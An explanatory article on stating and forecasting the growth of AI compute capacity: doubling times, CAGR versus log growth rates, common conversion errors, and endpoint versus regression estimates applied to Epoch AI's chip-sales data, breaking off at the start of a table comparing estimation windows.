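# Exponential growth and compound annual growth rates in forecasts of compute capacity

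## Compute capacity and the ways of stating its growth

Compute capacity is the amount of AI computing hardware in existence at a given time, measured in a stated unit. This hardware is mainly AI chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper processors or Google's TPU, which companies install by the thousand in data centres to train AI models and run them for users. People in the field call this computing power "compute". Forecasters usually describe its future by a rate of growth, which they state as a doubling time ("doubling every nine months"), a multiple ("2.5x a year") or a percentage ("70 percent a year"). Any constant rate can be written in all three forms, but a reader who confuses them can misjudge the total after five years by a factor of two, and in one common case by a factor of ten.

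Because chips differ widely in speed, the usual unit of compute capacity is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given computing speed. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, calculates H100e for its public database *AI Chip Sales* by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A Google TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. The calculation uses chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. The database counts delivered chips, including some not yet switched on and those that have been retired. Most of its 90 percent confidence intervals extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

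By this measure the world had more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites a Stanford University figure of 17.1 million for early 2026. Both figures measure the stock, which is all capacity in existence. The flow is the capacity chipmakers add in a period, and it can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the stock tripled while newly installed compute grew 2.7x over the year before.

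The growth rate also depends on the unit used to measure capacity, so a rate stated without its unit is hard to use. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put one year's growth at 2.6x for 8-bit computing speed and 4.6x for the capacity to run AI agents.

### Who forecasts it, and for what

Electricity planners have the most immediate need for forecasts of compute capacity. New power plants and grid connections take years, so utilities and governments want to know how much hardware will need power before anyone has ordered it. RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) extrapolated the growth in chip supply and projected that AI data centres worldwide would need 68 gigawatts by 2027. For comparison, California's total power capacity was 86 gigawatts in 2022. The projection depends on chip supply continuing to grow exponentially.

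Chipmakers and their suppliers also face long lead times. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that output rises only as fast as the slowest stage of production, from lithography machines through memory to final fabrication, almost all of which is done by one Taiwanese company, TSMC. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026. If quarterly sales of computing power grow 2.5x a year, they reach more than six times their starting level in that time.

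Market researchers publish forecasts for buyers and investors. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast by International Data Corp and the Chinese firm Inspur that China's AI computing power will grow at a compound annual growth rate (CAGR) of 50.3 percent from 2025 to 2030. A CAGR is the constant yearly rate that would take the start value to the end value over the period. At 50.3 percent a year, computing power doubles about every 20 months.

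Compute forecasts also feed into AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, because models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues make this connection directly in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. They project growth from about 20 million AI chips in 2026 to about 200 million by the end of 2028, based on a nine-month doubling time. This applies the doubling time to the number of chips, but Epoch AI's nine-month figure describes the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. Newer chips are faster, so the number of chips need not double that quickly.

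Regulators restrict access to compute and also use it to decide which AI developers to regulate. The United States limits exports of advanced chips to China, and several governments impose obligations on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. A fixed threshold covers more models as training compute grows. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest training run would reach a threshold ten times its size in about 17 months.

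### One curve, five notations

Let C₀ be capacity at the start and C(t) capacity after t years. If capacity grows by a fraction r each year, one year multiplies it by 1 + r, two years by (1 + r)², and so on. The same curve has three standard forms:

C(t) = C₀(1 + r)^t = C₀e^(kt) = C₀2^(t/D)

The *growth factor*, 1 + r, is the number by which the quantity is multiplied each year. *Percentage growth* is r times 100, so a growth factor of 1.7 means growth of 70 percent a year.

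The *log growth rate*, k, is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor, so k = ln(1 + r) and (1 + r)^t = e^(kt). Economists also call k the continuously compounded rate, because it would produce the same yearly result if growth were added at every instant instead of once a year. *Preliminaries*, an economics teaching text, explains that log growth rates over successive years can be averaged correctly, unlike annual percentages. For example, growth of 8 percent and then 4 percent is equivalent to 5.98 percent a year over the two years, slightly less than the simple average of 6 percent. On a chart with a natural logarithmic scale, constant growth appears as a straight line with slope k.

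The *doubling time*, D, is the time C(t) takes to grow from C₀ to 2C₀. At that point e^(kD) = 2, so D = ln 2 / k, or about 0.693/k. If the doubling time is m months, the annual growth factor is 2^(12/m). For example, a doubling time of nine months gives an annual growth factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.52.

*Orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year* counts factors of ten. It is the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor, or k/2.303. At 0.40 OOMs a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years.

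The dashboard lets readers view growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter in three of these notations: 2.5x a year, a doubling every 9 months, or 0.40 OOMs a year. This trend is the 150 percent row in the table below. The 230 percent row matches Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from January 2026, of 3.3x growth a year since 2022.

| Growth a year | Growth factor | Log growth rate (k) | Doubling time | OOMs a year | Equivalent monthly growth | Multiple after five years |
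|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25x | 0.223 | 37.3 months | 0.097 | 1.9% | 3.1x |
| 70% | 1.70x | 0.531 | 15.7 months | 0.230 | 4.5% | 14.2x |
| 100% | 2.00x | 0.693 | 12.0 months | 0.301 | 5.9% | 32x |
| 125% | 2.25x | 0.811 | 10.3 months | 0.352 | 7.0% | 57.7x |
| 150% | 2.50x | 0.916 | 9.1 months | 0.398 | 7.9% | 97.7x |
| 230% | 3.30x | 1.194 | 7.0 months | 0.519 | 10.5% | 391x |

The conversions are exact, but published figures are rounded, and compounding magnifies the rounding error. A doubling time published as nine months could be anything from 8.5 to 9.5 months. Over five years, compute capacity would grow 133x at 8.5 months and 80x at 9.5.

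The way growth is stated also affects how well people judge it. In an experiment on epidemics, reported in *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated the number of cases after 30 days; the right answer was about 13,000. Of those who saw a daily growth rate of 9 percent, 65 percent guessed too low, and the median answer was 5,000. Only 41 percent guessed too low when they saw the doubling time instead, and their median was 15,000. Both groups did badly with faster growth, to about a million cases: *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports median answers of 15,000 for the growth rate and 256,000 for the doubling time. These experiments did not test judgments about chips, but the growth in the first example is of a similar size: 9 percent a day for 30 days is a 13-fold increase, slightly less than 70 percent a year for five years.

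### Seventy percent a year, worked through

A capacity of 10 million H100e growing at 70 percent a year would reach 17 million after one year, 28.9 million after two, 49.1 million after three, 83.5 million after four and 142 million after five. Over the five years, capacity would multiply by 1.7^5, or 14.2. Although the growth rate is constant, the amount added each year would rise from 7 million H100e in the first year to more than 58 million in the fifth.

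When capacity grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, the log growth rate is ln 1.7 = 0.531. The doubling time is ln 2 / 0.531 = 1.31 years, or 15.7 months. Capacity therefore doubles 3.83 times in five years, and 2^3.83 is 14.2, the same as 1.7^5. The twelfth root of 1.7 is 1.045, so capacity grows about 4.5 percent a month.

### Where the conversions go wrong

A common mistake is to put an annual growth rate of 70 percent into the exponential formula as if it were k. The growth factor then becomes e^0.7, or 2.01x a year instead of 1.7x, and the five-year multiple becomes 33x instead of 14.2x. People who learned compounding from savings accounts have little reason to expect a gap that large. In an example from *Preliminaries*, $5,000 at 4.5 percent grows in two years to $5,460.13 with annual compounding and $5,470.87 with continuous compounding, a difference of less than $11. At 70 percent, it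 grows to $14,450 with annual compounding and $20,276 with continuous compounding.

Readers can also mistake a continuous growth rate for a compound annual rate. Researchers often estimate growth by fitting a straight line to the natural logarithm of past data, and the slope of that line is the continuous rate, k. For growth of 3.3x a year, the slope is 1.19. If a report gives this as "119 percent a year" without saying that the rate is continuous, readers will take it to mean growth of 2.19x a year. Economic databases guard against this by labelling their rates. The St. Louis Fed's *Data Units in FRED®* (2021), a guide to the bank's online data service, lists the compounded annual rate of change and the continuously compounded annual rate of change as separate units, and the user picks one.

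Another mistake is to convert an annual growth rate to a monthly one by dividing by 12. For 70 percent annual growth, this gives 5.83 percent a month, which compounds to a 97 percent increase after one year and 30x after five. Each month's growth builds on the months before it, so the monthly rate has to be smaller than a twelfth of the annual one. *How to Calculate an Annual Percentage Growth Rate* gives a similar example, in which the price of a box of cigars rises from $60 to $150 in 12 years. Dividing the total increase of 150 percent by 12 gives 12.5 percent a year, but the compound rate is 7.9 percent. Compounding 12.5 percent for 12 years would multiply the price by 4.1 instead of the actual 2.5. With months in place of years, the example matches the 150 percent row of the table.

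Converting growth over a short period to an annual rate requires compounding. BEA, the US agency that publishes GDP figures, raises the quarterly growth factor to the fourth power. In its example, quarterly growth of 0.99 percent becomes 4.02 percent a year. Multiplying by four would give 3.96 percent, a difference that hardly matters for GDP. But for a quantity growing 25.7 percent a quarter, multiplying by four gives 103 percent a year, while compounding gives 150 percent.

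Even a correctly compounded growth rate can mislead if it is based on an unusual period. BEA does not annualise its monthly series because this would exaggerate month-to-month changes too much. Chip shipments are at least as uneven. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, as the company moved to more powerful chips. Doubling in a quarter is equivalent to 16x growth a year, but a single change of product is not a sound basis for projecting that rate forward.

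The *rule of 70* estimates a doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. At 2 percent a year it gives 35 years, which is almost exactly right. At 70 percent it gives 1.0 year, but the true figure is 1.31 years.

The reason lies in the logarithm. The exact doubling time is 0.693/ln(1 + r), and for small r the logarithm is nearly equal to r itself, because

ln(1 + r) = r − r²/2 + r³/3 − …

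and the later terms are tiny. Replacing ln(1 + r) with r leaves 0.693/r, or 69.3 divided by the percentage, which people round to 70. At 2 percent the first term dropped, r²/2, is 0.0002. At 70 percent it is 0.245, more than a third of r, and the terms after it cancel only part of that. The rule in effect treats an annual percentage as a continuous rate, so it repeats the first mistake in this list in a form that looks harmless. It gets worse as growth gets faster: for 150 percent a year it gives 5.6 months where the answer is 9.1, and for 230 percent 3.7 months where the answer is 7.0. Dividing 69.3 by the log growth rate in percent works at any speed. For 70 percent a year that means 69.3/53.1, which is 1.31 years.

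Writers also mix up multiples and percentages in ordinary prose. A quantity that "grows 3x" ends at three times its starting value, which is growth of 200 percent, while one that "grows by 300 percent" ends at four times its starting value. The phrase "three times more" can mean either and is best avoided. Over five years, annual tripling multiplies capacity by 243, and annual growth of 300 percent multiplies it by 1,024. The mistake is easiest to make with numbers close to the 70 percent example, because 1.7x looks like 170 percent. Annual growth of 170 percent is a factor of 2.7, which multiplies capacity by 143 over five years instead of 14.

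## CAGR as a summary and constant growth as a forecast

A compound annual growth rate needs three inputs: a start value, an end value and the number of years between them. If capacity is C₀ at the start and C_T after T years,

CAGR = (C_T/C₀)^(1/T) − 1

For growth from 10 million to 142 million H100e in five years, the ratio is 14.2 and its fifth root is 1.70, so the CAGR is 70 percent.

DePauw University's *Growth Math*, a set of spreadsheet exercises, derives the CAGR formula by writing out constant growth year by year, C_T = C₀(1 + r)^T, and solving for r. A later exercise shows that the formula also works for quantities that do not grow at a constant rate. Students fill five cells with random numbers and calculate the CAGR from the first cell to the fifth. Replacing the three middle numbers does not change the result, so the CAGR alone gives no information about the path between the endpoints.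 Any series with positive start and end values has a CAGR, even if it stalled for three years or lost half its value on the way.

### The average behind the number

Let g₁, g₂, …, g_T be the growth factors of the successive years. Each year starts where the previous one ended, so the factors multiply to C_T/C₀. Taking natural logarithms turns that product into a sum, and dividing by T turns the sum into an average:

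ln(C_T/C₀)/T = (ln g₁ + ln g₂ + … + ln g_T)/T

The right-hand side is the average log growth rate over the period. Call it k̄. Raising e to the power of each side gives (C_T/C₀)^(1/T) = e^k̄, so

CAGR = e^k̄ − 1

A CAGR is the average of the yearly log growth rates, converted back into a yearly percentage. Students at DePauw University give an equivalent result: the CAGR equals the geometric mean of the yearly growth factors, minus 1. When the log growth rates are added, the values between the first and last cancel because each appears twice with opposite signs. For example, ln g₁ is ln C₁ − ln C₀ and ln g₂ is ln C₂ − ln C₁, so adding them cancels ln C₁.

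When growth is fast and uneven, an ordinary average of the yearly percentages is well above the CAGR. Suppose capacity grows by 150, 110, 70, 40 and 13.6 percent in five successive years. The log growth rates are 0.916, 0.742, 0.531, 0.336 and 0.128. They average 0.531, which converts to a CAGR of 70 percent and a five-year multiple of 14.2. The ordinary average of the percentages is 76.7 percent, and compounding at that rate would give a multiple of 17.2.

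A CAGR can also differ from the actual growth rate in every year it covers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew at roughly 6x a year in 2023 and has grown at about 2.5x a year since 2024. One year at 6x and two at 2.5x compound to 37.5x, a CAGR of 235 percent, or 3.35x a year.

### From summary to forecast

A CAGR becomes a forecasting model when someone adds an assumption about the growth factor that doesn't follow from the endpoints. They may assume that the factor was the same in every year of the period, which gives values between the endpoints, or that it will stay the same after the period ends, which gives values for later years.

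Forecasts of electricity use show how much it can matter to assume that growth will continue at the CAGR. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecasts that AI-optimised servers will use 175 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026 and 258 TWh in 2027, up from 95 TWh in 2025. Growth is 83.6 percent in 2025, 84.2 percent in 2026 and 47.8 percent in 2027. A CAGR of about 71 percent from 2024 to 2027 correctly summarises those three years. If growth continued at that rate for another three years, AI servers would use about 1,290 TWh in 2030, which is more than the just over 1,200 TWh Gartner expects all data centres to use that year, including conventional servers and cooling. If growth instead stayed at the 2027 rate of 47.8 percent, AI servers would use about 830 TWh in 2030.

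Market researchers often publish a CAGR alongside a forecast in which growth isn't constant. Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Physical Infrastructure Market Forecast to Reach $120 Billion by 2030* (2026) gives a 22 percent CAGR from 2025 to 2030 for makers of data centre power and cooling equipment. Most of that growth comes from new data centre capacity, but the firm expects growth in yearly capacity additions to peak in 2026 and slow steadily afterwards. Extending the 22 percent rate past 2030 would be a forecast that the firm did not make.

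A CAGR is calculated from the first and last values in a series and the time between them, so it can be quoted without assuming that growth was constant. Some writers argue that anyone who quotes a CAGR has already assumed constant growth. Smart Bear's *The Elephant in the room*, an essay on fast-growing companies, takes this view of a slide from the software company HubSpot that advertised a "41% CAGR". HubSpot's growth fell from about 60 percent a year to around 30 percent. Its revenue rose by $17 million in the first year of the series, then by $23 million, $28 million and $34 million, so the increases grew by a roughly constant amount instead of a constant percentage. The essay is right that the slide can lead readers to imagine a steady 41 percent, but the CAGR would be the same if the yearly growth rates had come in the opposite order.

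Constant growth is also a stronger assumption than it looks, because it usually can't hold for both a total and its parts. Suppose two companies start with equal capacity, and one grows 100 percent a year while the other grows 40 percent. Their combined capacity grows 70 percent in the first year. The faster company then makes up a growing share of the total, so combined growth reaches 88 percent in the fifth year. After five years the total is 18.7 times its starting level, compared with 14.2 times at a constant 70 percent. A forecaster who assumes a constant rate therefore has to choose whether it applies to the total or to the parts.

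### "Exponential" against "CAGR"

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year grows exponentially, so it is also a mistake, the opposite one, to treat "exponential growth" and "CAGR" as rival models. People who do this associate exponential growth with repeated doubling in science and technology, and CAGR with modest annual increases in business. They then think a forecaster has to decide which of the two better describes AI compute.

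The World Bank's *Methodologies* lists "exponential" and "geometric" growth rates as separate methods, but they describe the same curve. The exponential rate, which the bank uses for population and the labour force, is the logarithm of the ratio of the endpoints divided by the number of years. The geometric rate is the CAGR. For growth of 1.7x a year, the exponential rate is 53.1 percent and the geometric rate is 70 percent. The World Bank notes that neither method uses the values between the endpoints.

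The logarithmic formula gives a continuously compounded growth rate, but MeasuringWorth's *Note on Computation of Annualized Growth Rates* wrongly describes it as straight-line growth, in contrast to compounding. In the note's own example, a value rises from 100 to 110.25 in two years, which is 5 percent a year by the CAGR formula and 4.88 percent by the logarithmic one. Straight-line growth at 4.88 percent would bring the value to only 109.76. Compounded continuously, 4.88 percent gives 110.25, the same as 5 percent compounded yearly.

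At a constant rate, exponential growth and annual compounding are the same function. They differ only if yearly compounding happens in a single jump, as when a bank credits interest every December. Capacity would then rise in steps that meet the smooth curve once a year. Data centre operators install chips throughout the year, so there is no particular reason to prefer the stepped path as a description of compute capacity.

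The word "exponential" adds to the confusion. DePauw University notes that it means "really fast" in ordinary English, while in mathematics it means that an exponent is involved. An economy that grows 2 percent a year forever is growing exponentially in the mathematical sense.

People usually contrast a fast doubling time, measured over a few recent years, with a slower rate, smoothed over a long period or a broader market. BCG Henderson Institute's *Computing Power Lessons* (2024), for example, estimates that the world's total supply of computing has grown at a CAGR of about 60 percent since the 1970s, counting phones and personal computers as well as data centres. Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time, equivalent to about 2.5x a year, covers only AI chips sold since 2024. Over five years, the first rate gives 10.5x growth and the second gives 98x. This large difference comes from the period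 and the hardware each organisation chose. Expressing BCG Henderson Institute's rate as a doubling every 18 months and Epoch AI's as a CAGR of 150 percent would leave the forecasts built on them just as far apart.

### Three paths to 14.2x

The difference between a summary and a forecast is clearest when several paths share one CAGR. The table below shows capacity, as a multiple of its starting level, along three five-year paths. On the constant path, capacity grows 1.7x every year. On the fading path, the growth rate falls each year, with yearly factors of 2.5, 2.1, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.136. The accelerating path has the same factors in reverse order. All three end at 14.2x, so all three have a CAGR of 70 percent.

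| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Sum of year-end capacities | Time to reach 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.70 | 2.89 | 4.91 | 8.35 | 14.2 | 32.1 | 3.0 years |
| Fading | 2.50 | 5.25 | 8.93 | 12.5 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 1.9 years |
| Accelerating | 1.14 | 1.59 | 2.70 | 5.68 | 14.2 | 25.3 | 3.8 years |

The times to reach 5x assume smooth growth within each year. CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Uneven development on a global scale*, a chapter of an economics textbook, compares a CAGR to the slope of the line that joins the endpoints on a ratio scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The constant path is that straight line, the fading path curves above it, and the accelerating path curves below it. At the end of the second year, the fading path has more than three times the capacity of the accelerating one.

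The paths separate again if they are extended to a sixth year. If each continues at its most recent growth rate, the fading path reaches 16x, the constant path 24x and the accelerating path 35x. Applying the shared CAGR of 70 percent would give 24x for all three, which is a reasonable continuation only of the constant path.

### Questions for the endpoint and questions for the path

For some purposes the endpoint is enough. A utility estimating how much power a group of data centres will draw in year five needs only the capacity in that year and the power required per unit of capacity. A government comparing its projected capacity with another country's at a fixed date needs only the two capacities at that date. The answers are the same for all three paths, so a CAGR with a start value is sufficient.

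Total computation depends on the path, because hardware installed early runs for longer. The fading path therefore produces the most computation by the time all three paths reach the same final capacity. The sums in the table are only a rough measure of this, because they count chips that arrive in December as if they had been running since January. The area under each curve is a better measure. If capacity grows from a to b in one year at a constant exponential rate, the area for that year is (b − a)/ln(b/a). Adding the five years gives 24.9 for the constant path, 36.2 for the fading path and 17.8 for the accelerating path, where one unit is the work the starting capacity would do in a year if it ran all the time. The fading path allows about twice as much computation as the accelerating path, even though both have the same starting capacity, final capacity and CAGR.

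Total electricity use over the period also depends on the growth path, since it is power multiplied by time. If the power needed per unit of capacity stayed fixed, the fading path would use twice as much electricity as the accelerating one. In practice, newer chips need less power for the same computing speed, so forecasting electricity use also requires specifying when the older, less efficient hardware is installed.

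A CAGR also hides how much new capacity chipmakers would have to deliver each year. If capacity starts at 10 million H100e, they would have to add 58 million H100e in the fifth year on the constant path, 17 million on the fading path and 85 million on the accelerating path. A supplier that built factories for the wrong path could have five times the manufacturing capacity it needed, or only a fifth of it.

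Using a CAGR to forecast when a quantity will reach a threshold can give a date that is wrong by years. CORE Econ calculates that China's GDP per person grew at a CAGR of 4.52 percent from 1960 to 2010. At that rate it should have doubled in under 16 years, but the first doubling took 22 because growth was slow at first, and the next took only 13. The CAGR is correct for the 50 years as a whole, but it puts the first doubling more than six years too early. Compute grows much faster, so the errors are shorter, but the date of the 5x mark in the table still moves by almost two years. For someone estimating when AI developers will have enough hardware for a project, that may be most of the wait.

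### Checking a published CAGR

Anyone can easily recompute a published CAGR from its two endpoints, but the most common mistake is miscounting the years. A forecast table for 2025 to 2030 has six columns but covers only five years of growth. MeasuringWorth, for example, counts 1950 to 1965 as 15 years. If capacity grows 14.2x over the forecast table, the correct CAGR is 70 percent. Using six years, the number of columns, would give 56 percent, and using four would give 94 percent.

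BEA's formula for average annual growth handles forecasts that begin or end partway through a year. It raises the ratio of the final value to the initial value to the power m/n, where n is the number of periods between them and m is the number of periods in a year (12 if the periods are months).

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed story of rapid AI progress, projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 10x from March 2025 to December 2027, to 100 million H100e, and states the rate as 2.25x a year. The formula gives the same rate if the period runs from the beginning of March 2025 to the end of December 2027, which is 34 months, since 10^(12/34) is 2.25. Subtracting March 2025 from December 2027 gives 33 months and 2.31x a year. Subtracting only the years gives two years and 3.16x a year.

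Dean also gives the stock at the end of each year from 2023 to 2027 as 4 million, 8.5 million, 18 million, 40 million and 100 million H100e. These five values span four years, so the annual growth factor is the fourth root of 25, or 2.24, which is again close to the stated rate. Taking the fifth root instead would give 1.90. The yearly factors are 2.13, 2.12, 2.22 and 2.50, so even here growth speeds up towards the end, which the single rate doesn't show.

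Not every published figure passes. According to ABI Research's *Active Data Center IT Capacity by Operator* (2026), the world's active data centre capacity will grow from 24.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 147.1 gigawatts in 2035, at a CAGR of 23.8 percent. ABI Research's *Active Data Center IT Capacity by Workload* (2026), which draws on the same forecast, repeats all three numbers. The ratio of the endpoints is 6.03 and there are ten years between them, so the CAGR should be

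(147.1/24.4)^(1/10) − 1 = 0.197, or 19.7 percent

At 23.8 percent a year, 24.4 gigawatts would grow to 206 gigawatts in ten years, 40 percent more than the stated 147.1. Rounding in the endpoints can't explain the difference, since it would change the calculated growth rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Counting nine or eleven years instead of ten gives 22.1 or 17.7 percent, so a miscounted year doesn't explain it either.

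The forecast's breakdown by type of work doesn't add up to the stated starting point either. ABI Research expects AI workloads to account for 94.8 gigawatts in 2035, which leaves 52.3 gigawatts for what it calls legacy workloads. It gives CAGRs of about 31 percent for AI and 19 percent for legacy. At those rates, the two would have started at 6.4 and 9.2 gigawatts in 2025, for a total of 15.6 gigawatts, well short of 24.4. The published summaries don't explain either mismatch. A reader who quotes a growth rate from this forecast should also give the endpoints and note that they imply 19.7 percent.

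## Estimating a growth rate from past data

A forecaster who has a series of past values, not just the first and last, can calculate a single growth rate in several ways. The methods agree if growth was constant. AI chip sales did not grow at a constant rate, and one set of estimates for Nvidia gives growth rates from 2.5x to 3.7x a year, depending on the method and the starting quarter.

### Three estimators

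The *endpoint rate* is the CAGR of the previous section, (C_T/C₀)^(1/T) − 1. The *Statistical Yearbook for Asia and the Pacific 2008*, published by the UN's economic commission for the region (ESCAP), uses it for all average annual rates and calls it the geometric growth model. ESCAP acknowledges that continuous growth may be more realistic, but prefers annual compounding because many economic quantities are measured only once a year.

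The *mean log change*, k̄, is the average of the yearly changes in ln C. The values between the first and the last cancel, as in the previous section, so k̄ = (ln C_T − ln C₀)/T, which is the endpoint rate in logarithmic form. An average of thirteen quarterly log changes therefore depends on only two of the fourteen data points. The individual changes are still useful, because their spread shows how uncertain the average is.

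The *regression rate* does use every value. It comes from fitting a straight line, ln C_t = a + bt, by least squares, which means choosing the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. The slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(ln C_t − m)/Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date and m is the average of the logarithms. The growth factor is e^b. The World Bank uses this method wherever a series is long enough, and calculates no rate if more than half the observations are missing. UNCTAD's *Calculation methods*, from the UN's trade and development body, gives the same conversion, e^b − 1, and publishes regression rates alongside endpoint ones.

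The endpoint rate is an equally weighted average of the period-to-period log changes. The slope is also an average of these changes, but it gives more weight to those near the middle of the series. For n equally spaced values, the jth change has a weight of 6j(n − j)/(n(n² − 1)) in the slope. With 14 quarterly values, the middle change counts almost four times as much as the first or last.

### What moves each estimate

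Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of Nvidia's sales make a good test case. Epoch AI derives them from Nvidia's reported revenue and the prices of its chips, and compares the results with Nvidia's own statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell processors by October 2025. Adding up the chip types in Epoch AI's January 2026 data gives these totals, in thousands of H100e sold per quarter:

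| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 71 | 74 | 77 |
| 2023 | 92 | 212 | 343 | 450 |
| 2024 | 571 | 682 | 832 | 1,238 |
| 2025 | 1,699 | 1,897 | 2,373 | – |

The table leaves out the first quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2025 because Epoch AI's figures for them are incomplete. The figures measure sales, so their growth rate is that of the flow, not the stock.

The endpoint rate is sensitive to errors in its two values, especially over short periods. If one endpoint is wrong by a factor of f, the annual growth factor over T years is wrong by a factor of f^(1/T). A 20 percent error changes the growth factor by about 6 percent over three and a quarter years and by 13 percent over a year and a half. An error that affects every quarter in the same proportion doesn't change the rate, because it cancels in the ratio.

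Including an incomplete quarter can badly distort an estimated growth rate. Epoch AI's Nvidia figures for the last quarter stop on 26 October 2025 and total only 722,000 H100e. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the endpoint rate is 2.58x a year and the regression rate is 2.73x. Including the partial quarter would cut them to 1.14x and 1.66x. Regression reduces the effect of a bad value but does not remove it, and a bad value at either end of the series changes the fitted slope more than one in the middle.

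Regression is most sensitive to when fast growth happened. Over the 14 quarters in the table, the regression rate is 3.32x a year and the endpoint rate is 2.94x. Nvidia's sales grew fastest between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, near the middle of the period. Those four quarterly changes have 40 percent of the weight in the regression, but 31 percent in the endpoint rate.

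### The seven-month doubling time

Epoch AI's "Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months" (January 2026) fits a log-linear regression, the third method above, to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter since 2022 by all the large designers Epoch AI tracks. It estimates growth of 3.3x a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. This is equivalent to a doubling time of seven months, with an interval of six to eight.

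The interval comes from the standard error of the slope. If s is the typical distance of the points from the line, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared distances divided by n − 2, then

standard error of b = s/√Σ(t − t̄)²

The interval runs from b minus a multiple of this error to b plus the same multiple. For 90 percent confidence, the multiple is about 1.8 with 14 points and close to 1.6 with very many points. Raising e to the power of each end converts the interval to growth factors and makes it lopsided, so 4.1x is further from 3.3x than 2.7x is. Compounding widens the interval much more. Over five years, sales grow 143-fold at 2.7x a year, 391-fold at 3.3x and 1,159-fold at 4.1x.

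Such an interval covers one source of uncertainty, the scatter of the points around a straight line. It assumes that the growth rate was constant and that one quarter's distance from the line has no bearing on the next quarter's. Neither assumption holds for chip sales. In the regression on all 14 Nvidia quarters, sales are below the line for three quarters in a row up to early 2023, above it for the next five, and below it again in the last two. Part of the similarity between neighboring quarters comes from how Epoch AI builds the series. Nvidia's financial quarters do not match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI splits them by assuming a constant rate of sales within each. An error in one financial quarter therefore spreads into two calendar quarters.

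The uncertainty in an estimated growth rate depends heavily on the assumption about errors. Applied to the 14 Nvidia quarters, the standard formula gives a 90 percent interval from 3.0x to 3.7x a year. It assumes that sales return to a fixed trend after a good quarter. But a good quarter might instead raise the level of sales permanently, for example if Nvidia has secured more factory capacity. In that case, the natural estimate is the mean log change, and its uncertainty depends on how much the quarterly changes vary. The same data then give 2.94x a year, with an interval from 1.9x to 4.5x. Fourteen quarters are too few to settle which assumption is right, so there is little reason to trust the narrower interval.

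A close fit does not show that the growth rate was constant. The regression on the Nvidia data has an R² of 0.97, meaning the straight line accounts for 97 percent of the variation in log sales. But almost any series that grows 33-fold in three years would have a high R², even if its growth rate changed sharply along the way.

The January estimate also relies on incomplete data. Epoch AI's figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024, so sales appear to jump when these companies enter the data. Epoch AI did not correct for this, reasoning that the missing makers were less than 10 percent of production in the first quarter of 2024 and that the effect on growth was probably minimal. But in its published data, these makers account for about 25 percent of the H100e sold that quarter. Total sales rise 73 percent from the previous quarter, while sales by Nvidia and Google, the only two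 makers covered in both quarters, rise 30 percent. A jump of that size near the middle of the period raises the fitted growth rate.

### One rate over two periods

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 repeated the 3.3x rate, as Business Today reported. On 29 October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI replaced it with an estimate of about 2.5x a year since 2024, a doubling time of nine months. Growth in 2023 had been roughly 6x. Epoch AI attributes that surge to demand for AI training and use after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, demand that companies met largely with Nvidia's new H100.

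The new rate is outside the 90 percent interval of the old one. One reason is that the interval described the average rate since 2022, while the new rate describes growth since 2024. But anyone who had used the interval as a range for future growth would have excluded the rate Epoch AI now considers current. Over five years, the new rate gives a multiple only a quarter as large as the old rate does.

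The Nvidia data show how a single rate can hide changes like these. From the second quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2023, sales grew at an annual rate of only 1.4x. Over the next year they grew 6.2x, and from then until the third quarter of 2025 they grew at 2.6x a year. These periods last 0.75, 1 and 1.5 years, and their log growth rates are 0.334, 1.830 and 0.949. The average, weighted by length, is

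(0.75 × 0.334 + 1 × 1.830 + 1.5 × 0.949)/3.25 = 1.078

which is a growth factor of 2.94x, the endpoint rate for the whole series. Sales did not grow at about that rate in any of the three periods.

Most of the revision came from changing the window, the dates included in the calculation, and not from new information about 2026. The data Epoch AI had in January already showed the slower rate. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, sales by all the makers it tracks rose from 925,000 to 3.89 million H100e, an endpoint rate of 2.6x a year. This window also avoids the coverage problem, since the data include every maker throughout.

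### Choosing the window

A projection can depend more on the starting quarter than on the method. Every window in the next table ends in the third quarter of 2025, when Nvidia sold 2.37 million H100e, and the table extends each window's growth rate five years forward.

| Start of window | Sales at start (H100e) | Length | Endpoint rate | Five-year multiple | Regression rate | Five-year multiple |
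|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71,000 | 3.25 years | 2.94x | 219x | 3.32x | 403x |
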